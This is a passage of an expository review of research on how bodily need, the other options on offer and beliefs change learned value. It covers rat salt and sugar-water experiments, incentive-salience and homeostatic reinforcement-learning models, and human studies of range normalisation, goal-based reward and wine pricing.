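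A prediction-error learner with one stored value per action would not explain the thirsty group's preference either. These rats had never pressed the lever while thirsty, so no prediction error could have raised the value of pressing it when thirsty. They had learned on separate occasions that the lever brings sugar water and that sugar water is good when one is thirsty, and they had to combine the two.

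An apparent exception supports this interpretation. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the experiment with weaker sugar water, their rats favoured the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that very weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which every rat has drunk while thirsty. If so, the rats had completed their incentive learning before the experiment began. The same caution applies to the salt experiment, because it is hard to be sure that an animal has never had a relevant experience.

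In an early study of hunger, rats had to press a lever or pull a chain, then walk to a food tray and push open its flap to eat. Balleine noticed that rats trained while hungry and tested when full still pressed the lever energetically but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Within the same session and for the same food, each rat therefore behaved as if its current hunger mattered at the tray but not at the lever. The smell of food at the flap might have explained this, but a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters only slightly for actions just before the outcome and more for those further away.

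Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had planned his trip using the value watermelon had before he was sick, and that value changed only when he was near the fruit again. A choice made at a distance can therefore be poor evidence of how much someone will like the result, even if they know exactly what the result will be.

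### Kappa: adjusting a learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a way for the body to change a cue's pull without any new learning. Incentive salience is their term for the quality that makes a cue or reward attractive and hard to ignore. They also call it "wanting", and keep it separate from the pleasure of the reward, since the two can come apart in addiction. In their model the learned value stays as it was, and a bodily factor, κ (kappa), adjusts it at the moment the animal meets the cue:

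Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ(sₜ) is the cue's pull in the present state, rₜ is the learned reward, and r̃ is that reward after the body has adjusted it. The last term is the discounted value of whatever follows, as in ordinary prediction-error learning. The adjustment can take either of two forms:

- Multiplication: r̃ = κ × r
- Addition: r̃ = r + log κ

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, so multiplying by κ or adding log κ changes nothing. An appetite raises κ above 1, and having had enough lowers it below 1.

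Multiplication works well for a reward that was already good. A food cue worth 1.3 rises to 2.6 if hunger doubles κ, and falls to 0.26 if a large meal cuts κ to 0.2. But it gives the wrong answer for the salt lever. Multiplying −1.3 by 5 gives −6.5, which would make the lever even more disgusting to a rat that needs salt. Adding ln κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61, or about 0.3, which makes the lever mildly attractive. The sign changes only if κ exceeds about 3.7, so a slight shortage of sodium would make the lever less repulsive but not appealing.

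Multiplying values by a negative κ would also turn disgust into desire, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would reverse the order of preference within a group. If three foods are worth 1, 2 and 3, multiplying by −1 makes the favourite the worst. Adding the same amount to each value keeps the order, which fits their argument that in most real cases the best of a group remains the best even when the whole group has become unpleasant.

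The model allows each appetite its own κ, so a need for salt does not change the value of the sugar lever. But the rat must then know which κ applies to which lever, and a stored value of −1.3 does not include that information. The formula therefore depends on the same knowledge of outcomes that Dayan and Berridge describe, which makes it a larger addition to prediction-error learning than it appears.

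The model also has no rule for calculating κ from the amount of sodium in the blood, so the user has to set κ and choose between multiplication and addition based on whether the value is known to change sign. The model can describe the reversal in the salt experiment, but it would not have predicted it from the state of the rat's body. The recordings don't settle whether multiplication or addition is right. Firing rates can't go below zero, so the rise in the ventral pallidum could reflect an attraction that went from absent to strong, rather than a change from aversion to attraction. The best evidence for addition is that the rats went from avoiding the lever to seeking it.

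A related model, *Reward Bases* (2024), stores a separate learned value for each kind of reward and weights each one by current need. When an animal has eaten its fill of one food, the weight for that food drops, and so does the value of every cue for it. This would explain why the dopamine response to a cue drops at once when its reward loses value. The model could also explain the salt lever result if the weight for salt were negative in a normal state and positive during a shortage, though something would still have to set the weight correctly the first time.

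### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body and derive reward from it. The body keeps variables such as temperature, blood sugar and water close to their setpoints. The further it is from those setpoints, the greater what they call drive, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive:

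D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, with one number, hᵢ, for each variable. The setpoint for that variable is h*ᵢ, and K is the change the outcome makes to the body. The exponents n and m set how steeply drive grows with distance from the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single variable is the square of its distance from the setpoint.

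Suppose the setpoint for sodium is 100, in arbitrary units, and a squirt of salt solution adds 4.

| Sodium before the squirt | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| 98 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 94 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 90 | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The same squirt is bad for a rat in balance and very good for one that is badly depleted. Unlike the kappa model, this one derives the change of sign from the state of the body, so the modeler doesn't have to specify it in advance. It also predicts that a dose can be too large. For the rat at 90, a dose of 10 earns a reward of 100, a dose of 20 leaves it as far above the setpoint as it was below and earns nothing, and a dose of 25 earns −125.

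One need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. A rat that is 3 units short of water and lacks nothing else gets a reward of 5 from drinking one unit, since drive falls from 9 to 4. If it is also 4 units short of food, drive falls only from about 18.4 to 16.5, so the same drink gives a reward of about 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that a strong need suppresses unrelated ones, as when hunger reduces interest in sex.

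They also proved that an agent that maximises this kind of reward will keep its body as close to balance as possible, provided it discounts the future. For example, suppose two rats at 90 both get back to 100 in three steps, the first through 94 and 98 and the second through 92 and 94. Without discounting, each collects a total reward of 100, because each has removed a drive of 100, so neither route is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first rat collects 96.0 and the second 90.4. In general, the discounted total equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the drives along the way, so the route with the most reward is the one with the least time spent far from balance. On this account, discounting helps keep an animal alive, although the proof does not determine how steep it should be.

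Food takes time to reach the blood, but animals find it rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how food or drink will change the body's internal state, and calculates reward from that estimate. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though the water in the stomach still quenched their thirst. A sweetener without calories would be rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect nourishment it doesn't provide.

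If evolution has built in the estimate that a salty taste means more sodium, a sodium-depleted rat that expects the taste could calculate a positive reward even though it has no memory of enjoying salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory this way to model how salty taste and the need for sodium combine to shape dopamine responses.

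The definition of reward leaves open how a cue comes to predict it, and the theory has trouble explaining both sets of experiments. A version that stores a value for each action in each bodily state predicts that the depleted rat won't approach the lever, because it has no experience of that state. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that learns which taste to expect and calculates the reward from present need. This version correctly predicts that the rat will go straight to the salt lever, but it also predicts that thirsty rats will go straight to the lever for sugar water, and Dickinson and Balleine's rats showed no such preference without experience.

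Keramati and Gutkin in turn criticise the kappa model for depending only on the body's present state, when animals also prepare for future needs. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. If a cue comes before each injection of alcohol, rats learn over several days to warm themselves when the cue appears, and if the injection doesn't follow, their temperature rises above normal. Their temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so κ reflects no need to warm up. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, warming up early is rewarding because it prevents a larger deviation later.

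Keramati and Gutkin's theory applies only to things that the body regulates around a setpoint, so for now it leaves out much of what people care about. They say that extending it to the rewards of company or novelty remains a key challenge.

### Two routes from need to value

Byrnes proposes that the salt and sugar-water experiments had different results because bodily need can change value in two ways, and each experiment allowed only one of them.

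One way bodily need changes value is through the learned valence guess, which has feelings of thirst as one of its inputs. A rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty learns that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. Later, when it is thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever to get sugar water, the guess is high and it presses. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty has no basis for a high guess.

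The other route uses more specific predictions, such as that a salty taste is coming, which may prepare the body by making the mouth water. According to Byrnes, the brain learns these predictions but sends them to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain rules such as "if the body is short of salt and salt is coming, this is good". In the salt experiment, the rats' prediction stayed the same from one day to the next, but the injections changed how the innate circuits responded to it, and that response overrode the old, negative guess.

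Dickinson and Balleine's rats presumably had an innate rule about thirst as well. Byrnes suggests the rule did not help them because specific bodily predictions fade quickly with delay, distraction and intervening steps, while the valence guess extends much further ahead. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, but to get sugar water a rat had to press the lever, walk to another part of the cage and open a flap. By the time it reached the flap, the drink was close enough for the specific prediction to take over, which would explain why flap-opening changes with need immediately.

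Byrnes compares this with someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, they are spell-checking a cover letter. The hope of romance still makes the task appealing enough to continue, but their heart doesn't race as it would if the crush were about to walk into the room.

In January 2026 Byrnes conceded that this was too simple. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the distant idea of eating one would probably have made him feel sick, so some bodily predictions must respond to more distant ideas than the theory first allowed. Byrnes offers possible explanations, such as several nausea predictors that differ in sensitivity and can train one another. These are plausible, but they make it harder to say in advance how distant an idea can be and still trigger a given prediction.

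Dayan and Berridge instead separate learning about cues, where an outcome comes regardless of what the animal does, from learning about actions that produce an outcome. Both kinds of learning can be model-based, but Dayan and Berridge propose that the models get their values from different sources. When a cue calls up an expected taste, the brain can revalue that taste according to the body's current state. When an animal considers an action, it relies on its memory of how much it enjoyed the outcome, so after its needs change, it may have to taste the outcome again to update that value.

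In the simplest case, a cue that predicts an outcome may activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome itself, and so take on part of its appeal. Pigeons, for example, peck differently at a key that predicts food than at one that predicts water. But animals don't mistake the cue for the outcome. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival means food will greet and groom the newcomer rather than try to eat it.

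Dayan and Berridge also propose an explanation for why a cue sometimes keeps its appeal after its outcome has become worthless. With long training, the expected outcome may become less specific, changing from a particular food to something like "tasty food". Similarly, someone who smells cooking from a nearby building may feel hungry without knowing what is being cooked, and learning that one dish is bad would not make the smell less appealing.

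In both explanations, the salt-depleted rat keeps an accurate expectation of salt and something innate gives it a new value. Byrnes objects mainly to calling that innate part a "model". A learned model of the world can predict that jumping into a lake will ruin a phone, whereas a circuit for salt shortage only responds in a fixed way, without predicting anything. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects where one would look in the brain.

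They differ more over why Dickinson and Balleine's rats failed. Byrnes's explanation is the distance between the lever and the drink, and Dayan and Berridge's is that pressing the lever is an action. The evidence from the flap is ambiguous. Opening it is also an action, yet hunger affected it immediately, which supports Byrnes. But the sight of the flap comes just before food, so it is also a cue, and approaching it might be much like approaching the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge themselves note that both cues and actions seem to respond less to a change in value the further they are from the outcome.

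An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983 shows how hard it is to separate the accounts. In outline, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water for free, while another pressed for plain water and got salt water for free. When the experimenters made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often, though it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had tasted more salt in training pressed more, whether or not pressing had produced the salt. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself had become a cue for salt, which made the rats eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. Dayan and Berridge could explain the result in much the same way.

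A better test would vary one thing at a time, since the salt and sugar-water experiments differ in the need involved, the delay, and whether the rat had to act. If Byrnes is right, a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt should make the lever much less attractive when rats first encounter it after salt depletion. Researchers could also train hungry rats with a lever that appears just before a squirt of sugar water, then make them thirsty. This would show whether the instant change happens only with salt. Byrnes allows that it might, because bodily predictions could differ in how easily they form and how far they reach.

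The most informative experiment would have the rat earn a squirt of salt delivered immediately and directly into its mouth. Byrnes's account predicts that a newly salt-depleted rat would start working for it at once. If animals value actions only by remembering past enjoyment, the rat would first have to taste the salt while depleted. The action should not be aimed at any particular object, because a lever that produces salt is also a cue for salt, so the rat might instead earn the salt by turning in a circle.

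These experiments would all leave open a simpler possibility, which Byrnes thinks is less likely but worth checking. The rats in the salt experiment may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium while growing up, and their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned from this that salt is good when they lack it, then applied that to a much stronger solution, just as other rats seem to have treated weak sugar water as water. To rule this out, researchers would have to control both the rats' sodium levels and the taste of their food from birth. If the lever still attracted them at the first encounter, the case for an innate rule would be much stronger.

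## How the other possible outcomes change value

The value of an outcome can depend on what else was available, even when the body's needs stay the same. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream, their favourite of the two flavours a cart usually sells. The person then notices that the cart now has pistachio, which they like even more, and the chocolate becomes less satisfying.

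That disappointment may pass quickly, but the comparison could also affect what the person learns. If the brain stores how an outcome compared with its alternatives rather than how good it was, those alternatives will keep influencing choices long after they stop being available.

### The transfer test

Researchers study this in two stages. First, people learn about options, usually abstract symbols on a screen, that always appear in the same pairs. They pick a symbol, see how many points it earns, and gradually learn which one in each pair is better. This stage reveals little about how they store value, because someone who knows the average points for both symbols will make the same choices as someone who knows only which is better. In the second stage, the transfer test, the experimenters offer new pairs of symbols taken from different old pairs, usually without showing the points earned.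 People have to rely on the values they stored, and absolute and relative values can lead to different choices.

In a standard version, one pair of symbols gives either 10 points or nothing, and another gives either 1 point or nothing. In each pair, one symbol gives points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Range normalisation scores the best outcome in a setting as 1 and the worst as 0, so 10 points in the first pair and 1 point in the second both score 1. If people learn from these scores instead of the points, the value of each symbol settles at its average score.

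| Symbol | Average points | Range-normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The critical choice in the transfer test is between the symbol worth 2.5 points and the one worth 0.75. Someone who stored absolute values will take the 2.5-point symbol, but someone who stored range-normalised values will compare 0.25 with 0.75 and take the other, which is worth less than a third as much.

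In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024), Anllo, Bavard and colleagues gave this task to 561 people in countries including Argentina, Morocco, India, Japan and the United States. The preprint, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023), reports that participants chose the better symbol in the critical pair only 33% of the time on average, half a standard deviation below chance (d = −0.5). Accuracy was below 50% in every country. The participants came from a wide range of cultures, but most were young, with an average age of 24.

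Two other choices in the test suggest that these people stored almost purely relative values. When they chose between the symbols worth 7.5 and 0.75 points, which have the same relative value, they took the first only 56% of the time, although it was worth ten times as much. Between the symbols worth 7.5 and 0.25 points, they took the first about 70% of the time. That choice is the same in relative terms as the critical one, 0.75 against 0.25, in which 67% took the symbol with the higher relative value.

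The poorer symbol in the critical pair paid out more often, but caution can't explain why people chose it. When Anllo and colleagues offered the same people the same choices as lotteries, with the amounts and probabilities shown, the participants chose the better option in that pair about 60% of the time. Lottery choices also varied much more between countries than choices based on learning did.

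The reversal is sometimes weaker. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed eight earlier versions of the task and found that the 800 participants chose the better symbol in the critical pair 42% of the time.

### An efficient code and its cost

Neurons have a maximum firing rate and their firing is noisy, so a group of neurons can signal only a limited number of distinct values. Suppose it can signal ten. If those ten levels cover 0 to 10 points, each level spans a whole point, so the symbols worth 0.75 and 0.25 points fall in the same level and the learner can't tell them apart. If the levels instead cover only the range of the present pair, from 0 to 1 point, the two symbols fall in the eighth and third levels and are easy to distinguish.

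This may be why the participants in the 11 countries learned to choose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair, even though the symbols differed by 5 points in one kind and half a point in the other.

Range adaptation causes problems when options appear outside the setting in which people learned about them. A stored value of 0.25 can mean 2.5 points or 0.25 points, depending on the range. Someone who also remembered the range could multiply 0.25 by 10 and 0.75 by 1, and would then choose correctly. People's mistakes in the transfer test suggest that they either don't store the range or don't use it. *Range-adapting reinforcement learning and memory*, a project description from the French national research agency (ANR), proposes that range adaptation makes the best use of the brain's capacity locally but loses the ability to apply learned values in new contexts. This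 trade-off suits an animal that usually meets the same options together, but not one whose options are often reshuffled.

The resulting preferences are inconsistent in that the same payment can have two different values depending on where a person came across it. They need not be circular, because the stored scores still put all the symbols in a single order. Someone who wants as many points as possible gives up 1.75 points on average each time they choose wrongly in the critical pair.

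### Gains, losses and partial rescaling

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people rescale losses as well as gains. Sixty participants learned about four pairs of symbols. One pair could win them €1 and another 10 cents, and the other two pairs could lose them the same amounts. As before, one symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of the win or loss and the other had a 25% chance.

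In the transfer test, people chose the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, 71% of the times it was offered. They chose the worse symbol from the €1 winning pair, worth 25 cents, only 41% of the time. People even chose the better symbol of a losing pair, which lost them 2.5 cents on average, more often than the worse symbol of a winning pair, which won them 2.5 cents (56% to 42%). These percentages include choices against all the other symbols, but the reversals also appeared when people chose directly between the two symbols.

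To explain the second reversal, a model has to move the zero point as well as stretch the scale. Bavard and colleagues used this formula:

R_relative = R/|V| + max(0, −V/|V|)

R is the outcome and V is the amount at stake in that pair, which is negative if the pair brings losses. The first term divides the outcome by the size of the stake. The second adds 1 in a losing pair and nothing in a winning pair. If the stake is a loss of 10 cents, losing it scores −1 + 1 = 0, and losing nothing scores 0 + 1 = 1, the same as winning in a winning pair.

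Purely relative values didn't fit the choices best, and neither did purely absolute ones. The best of the five models mixed the two:

R_hybrid = w × R_relative + (1 − w) × R_absolute

The weight, w, is 0 for someone who stores only absolute values and 1 for someone who stores only relative ones. With w at 0.5 and amounts in euros, the 25% chance of €1 is worth 0.25 and the 75% chance of 10 cents is worth 0.375 + 0.0375, or about 0.41, so the person prefers the symbol that pays less on average. The 75% chance of €1 is worth 0.75, still the most of the three. The mistake between the first two symbols appears once w exceeds about 0.26, so even modest rescaling can produce it.

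The weight also seems to depend on circumstances. Relative coding developed gradually as people learned. It was stronger when they could see what the other symbol would have paid, and in people who could afterwards describe the task's structure. Better information about a setting therefore made the values people learned there less useful elsewhere.

### Range or divisive normalisation

Range normalisation is one of two main proposals for how the brain rescales outcomes:

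R_norm = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are the worst and best outcomes in the setting. The other proposal, divisive normalisation, comes from research on perception and was long the dominant view. It divides each outcome by the sum of all the outcomes on offer:

R_norm = R/(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

The two rules make nearly the same predictions in many experiments with pairs of options. Their predictions differ when the number of options changes, because adding an option increases the sum but need not change the best or worst outcome. Bavard and Palminteri (*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, 2023) therefore had people learn about pairs and trios of symbols, and usually showed them how many points every symbol gave. The table's first column gives each symbol's average points, and the other two give the values that each rule would store.

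| Points | Range normalisation | Divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0, 1 | 0.22, 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.15, 0.33, 0.52 |
| 14, 86 | 0, 1 | 0.14, 0.86 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.09, 0.33, 0.57 |

If the brain uses divisive normalisation, people should like the best symbol in a trio much less than the best symbol in a pair. Across the first three experiments, with 50 people each, people chose the best symbols from trios slightly more often than the best ones from pairs (d = 0.34). Neither rule predicts this difference, but it is the opposite of the one divisive normalisation predicts.

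Bavard and Palminteri also fitted each model to people's choices during learning and measured how well it predicted their choices in the transfer test. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. The average score was −117 for range normalisation, −143 for divisive normalisation, and −275 for a model with absolute values. Three more experiments, with another 150 people and a different set of points, gave the same ranking.

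Range normalisation still made two errors. It scores the best symbol in every set as 1, but people chose the 86-point symbols more often than the 50-point ones, which suggests they had kept some information about absolute value. It also scores the middle symbol of each trio halfway between the other two, but people treated it as barely better than the worst. Bavard and Palminteri corrected the second error by raising each normalised score to a power that averaged 2.97. This lowers the middle symbol's score from 0.5 to about 0.13 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It improved the model's average fit score to −98, but it doesn't explain why people undervalue the middle symbol.

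One possible reason is that people almost never chose the middle symbol. In two further experiments, with 100 people each, the best symbol in some trios was shown but could not be chosen in half or three quarters of the trials, so people often chose the middle one. They later valued it far more highly than the middle symbol of an ordinary trio, with effect sizes above 3, even though the two symbols were worth the same points and came from trios with the same range. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to outcomes they obtain than to ones they forgo, and their model uses a different exponent for each kind of outcome.

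In all eight experiments, people also rated how many points each symbol gave on average, from 0 to 100. In the first three, choices simulated from these ratings closely matched the actual choice rates (rank correlation 0.99). A symbol that gave 50 points was rated higher when 50 was the best outcome in its set than when it was the middle one. The distortion therefore affects people's beliefs about the options as well as their choices.

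### Rewarding oneself for the better choice

Molinaro and Collins argue that the brain may not rescale outcomes at all. They propose that people set themselves the goal of picking the best option available, and give themselves an internal reward when they succeed. (Goals may be a much more general source of value, but this model needs only the one.) The total reward is:

R_total = w × G + (1 − w) × R

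G is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. R is the actual payment, scaled so that the largest payment equals 1. In the ice cream example, the person gets the usual pleasure of chocolate, but not the extra reward for having made the best choice.

For the 10-point and 1-point pairs, this gives much the same answer as rescaling. Molinaro and Collins estimated an average w of 0.56 for those 800 people. At that value, the 25% chance of 10 points is worth about 0.25 and the 75% chance of 1 point about 0.45. In the 2018 experiment with gains and losses, the goal model and the hybrid model are mathematically equivalent, though their explanations differ.

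The goal model has an advantage with trios because it needs no power to keep the middle symbol's value close to the worst symbol's. The middle symbol is never the best one on offer, so it brings no internal reward. The actual payment still adds some value, so 86 points is worth more than 50. Simulations of the goal model reproduced both patterns.

Existing data didn't clearly favour either account. The goal model best described about 34% of the 800 people and range normalisation 19%, with the rest divided among other models. For the 60 people in the 2018 study, range normalisation was slightly ahead, by 52% to 45%. In a third dataset of 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder, the goal model was ahead by 50% to 39%.

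Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment to separate the two. Fifty people learned about two trios of symbols, each with symbols paying about 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a trio were available, and sometimes only two. The middle symbol appeared in a pair 20 times per trio, always with the worst symbol in the first trio and always with the best in the second. As a result, the first trio's middle symbol was the best one available in half of its 40 appearances, while the second trio's never was.

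Range normalisation gives both middle symbols the same value because they have the same points and range, while the goal model gives the first a higher value. When people had to choose between them, they took the first 76% of the time. They rated the first at 56 points on average and the second at 39. The goal model best described 83% of participants, and range normalisation best described 9%. A second sample of 55 people produced the same results.

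A defender of range normalisation could reply that people treated each pair as a separate setting. The first middle symbol would then often have scored 1, as the better of the two, and the second would have scored 0. To make this less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment that kept the unavailable symbol and its points on the screen, and the results were the same. Still, range normalisation makes no definite prediction until the setting is defined, and with a narrow enough definition, the two models are very hard to distinguish.

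The goal model also requires people to work out whether each outcome meets their goal. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) proposes that this uses working memory at first but becomes automatic once people have learned a simple rule.

### Choosing what one has chosen before

A third explanation for the results with the two middle symbols is that people may be inclined to choose the first one again because they chose it much more often during learning. People who try to earn points will choose it whenever it appears with just the worst symbol, but will hardly ever choose the second middle symbol.

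*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) tested this idea with nine new tasks and six earlier datasets, covering about 700 people. In its model, people learn absolute values in the ordinary way. Each option also has a repetition bias, which moves towards 1 when a person chooses that option and towards 0 when they choose another from the same set. People then choose according to the sum of each option's value and bias.

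In one task, the better symbol in each of two pairs paid out 70% of the time. The other symbol paid out 50% of the time in the first pair and 40% in the second. The 70% symbol stands out more in the second pair, so a relative learner should prefer it to the 70% symbol in the first, and Wagner and colleagues argue that the goal model predicts the same. But people saw the first pair 50 times during learning and the second only 30 times. In the first trial of the transfer test, 71% of the 49 participants chose the symbol from the first pair. When both pairs had appeared equally often in a similar task, 73% had chosen the symbol that stood out more. However, seeing the first pair more often also gave people more chances to learn what it paid, so they may have preferred the symbol they were surer about.

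The repetition model fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and second best in the other three. It did better than range normalisation and the goal model on the 2018 data with gains and losses, and on the two experiments in which the best symbol was sometimes unavailable. But in those two experiments, it fitted even better when Wagner and colleagues left the repetition bias out of the trials without the best symbol. This is puzzling, because people kept choosing the middle symbol in those trials.

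The reanalysis didn't include the 10-point and 1-point pairs, and whether repetition can explain the reversal there depends on the scale of the values. If someone picks the better symbol in each pair 80% of the time, the repetition bias settles at around 0.8 for the better symbols and 0.2 for the worse ones. Adding this bias to the expected value in points gives 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 for a 25% chance of 10 points and 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55 for a 75% chance of 1 point, so the person chooses correctly. If the points are divided by 10, the totals are 0.45 and 0.875, and the person chooses the worse symbol. An earlier study of these pairs found that habit alone could not account for people's choices, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of scale may have been part of the reason.

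If repetition is the right explanation, researchers may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the transfer test about what people store. They infer stored values from choices, but a person with accurate absolute values and a habit of picking familiar winners would make the same mistakes as a person with relative values. However, Wagner and colleagues found that people also gave higher ratings to symbols they had chosen more often, even when the symbols paid equally well (r = 0.43). Repetition may therefore change how good an option seems as well as how readily people pick it, although the correlation doesn't establish which came first. Wagner and colleagues also accept that rescaling and goals may operate alongside repetition, and that their tasks weren't designed to separate the models as sharply as possible.

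People may also differ in how they store value. Hoxha and Palminteri (2025), in *Introducing the CORTEX database*, combined 31 experiments with 2,534 participants and compared three models. On one standard measure of fit, range normalisation was best for 1,254 people and absolute values for 1,094. On another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, absolute values were best for 1,481 and range normalisation for 916. The third model, which compares each outcome with the average for its setting, came last on both. The comparison didn't include the goal or repetition models, so one of those might better describe some of the people classed as using range normalisation.

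Even the "absolute" part of a hybrid model may be relative to a wider range of outcomes. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) uses a model that scores each outcome against both the range of the current trial and the range of the whole experiment, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. On this view, people always judge outcomes against some range, and the experiments measure how wide that range is.

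Relative values don't seem to depend on language or on knowing about points. Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues found them in rats as well as in people, according to a research summary by Bordeaux Neurocampus, a neuroscience centre.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns choices and estimates of points, so it bears only indirectly on valence. The most relevant experiment is one by Hayes and Wedell, which Molinaro and Collins describe. During learning, Hayes and Wedell occasionally asked some participants how they felt about an option and others how many points they expected from it. In the transfer test, the original pairings influenced participants who had estimated points less than those who had reported feelings. This suggests that feelings reflect comparisons more than numerical estimates do, which would fit Parr and colleagues' finding that people's feelings depend partly on what they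 would have got from the other option. It also suggests that an experimenter can change the values people learn just by asking a different question.

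## How beliefs, appraisals and goals change valence

Someone who feels afraid while walking alone at night may start to sort their surroundings into safe and dangerous places, and a route they have always found comfortable can become unpleasant. The route now means something different to them, although nothing bad has ever happened there and their other options are the same as on any other night. Sotala takes this example from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby.

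Under simple association, a thing takes on the valence of whatever has accompanied or followed it, so the route would stay pleasant until something bad happened there. Changes of meaning are therefore a good test of how much association can explain about valence.

### The same emotion from unlike events

According to appraisal theories, an emotion results from a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. People feel sad, for example, when they judge that something they value is gone for good. Sadness makes them passive and less inclined to pursue what they lost, which saves effort if nothing can bring it back.

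The psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, whom Sotala quotes, point out that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if a person sees them as losses. The two events have almost no physical features in common. Seeing an event as a loss can also cause sadness when nobody has experienced that kind of event before. For example, if people learned to clone themselves, a man who wanted to do so but believed he had lost the ability would be sad.

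Association could explain part of this. The man's earlier losses felt bad, so the concept of loss may have acquired negative valence. But he still has to recognise the new situation as a loss, and associations between valence and physical features don't explain how he does that. Sotala suggests that appraisals help with learning because they identify which situations a learner should treat as similar, even if the situations look nothing alike.

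Carruthers uses "appraisal" more broadly than many appraisal theorists, who often seem to mean something like a judgment. For him, an appraisal can be a learned association or an inborn response, so appraisal and association are compatible. Later beliefs can strengthen or weaken the feelings and urges an appraisal triggers. The interesting cases are those where a new belief changes the feeling without any new experience of its object.

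The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with many appraisal theorists about how emotions arise. In her constructionist theory, the brain makes emotions by using learned concepts to categorise feelings that differ in valence and arousal, not through separate inborn mechanisms for fear, anger and sadness. An appraisal theorist would say that seeing an event as a loss triggers sadness, while Barrett would say that the brain constructs sadness by interpreting an unpleasant feeling as sadness in that situation. The meaning of the event matters in both theories, so Roseman and Smith's examples don't show which is right.

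### The price of a wine

Researchers can change what people believe about a wine without changing the wine itself. Plassmann and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, showed people a supposed price for each wine and scanned their brains as they drank it. According to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, twenty volunteers tasted what they thought were five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. There were only three wines, two of which appeared twice at different prices. One that actually sold for $90 was presented both at that price and as a $10 wine.

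The volunteers liked the same wine much more when told it cost $90 than when told it cost $10. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that many researchers think encodes how pleasant an experience is, also rose with the stated price. When they later tasted the samples without prices, they liked the cheapest wine best.

Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, was careful about what this meant. Strictly speaking, he said, the only hard finding was the change in brain activity, although he found it hard to believe that the experience itself stayed the same. He also suggested why the brain might work this way. Its measurement of pleasantness is noisy, so it can improve the measurement by adding other information, such as the price. One simple version is a weighted average:

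felt pleasantness = w × expected pleasantness + (1 − w) × pleasantness suggested by taste

The weight on the expectation, w, should be larger when the expectation is more reliable than the taste. If the taste suggests 5 out of 10, the price suggests 8 and w is 0.25, the wine feels like a 5.75. If the price suggests 2, the same wine feels like a 4.25.

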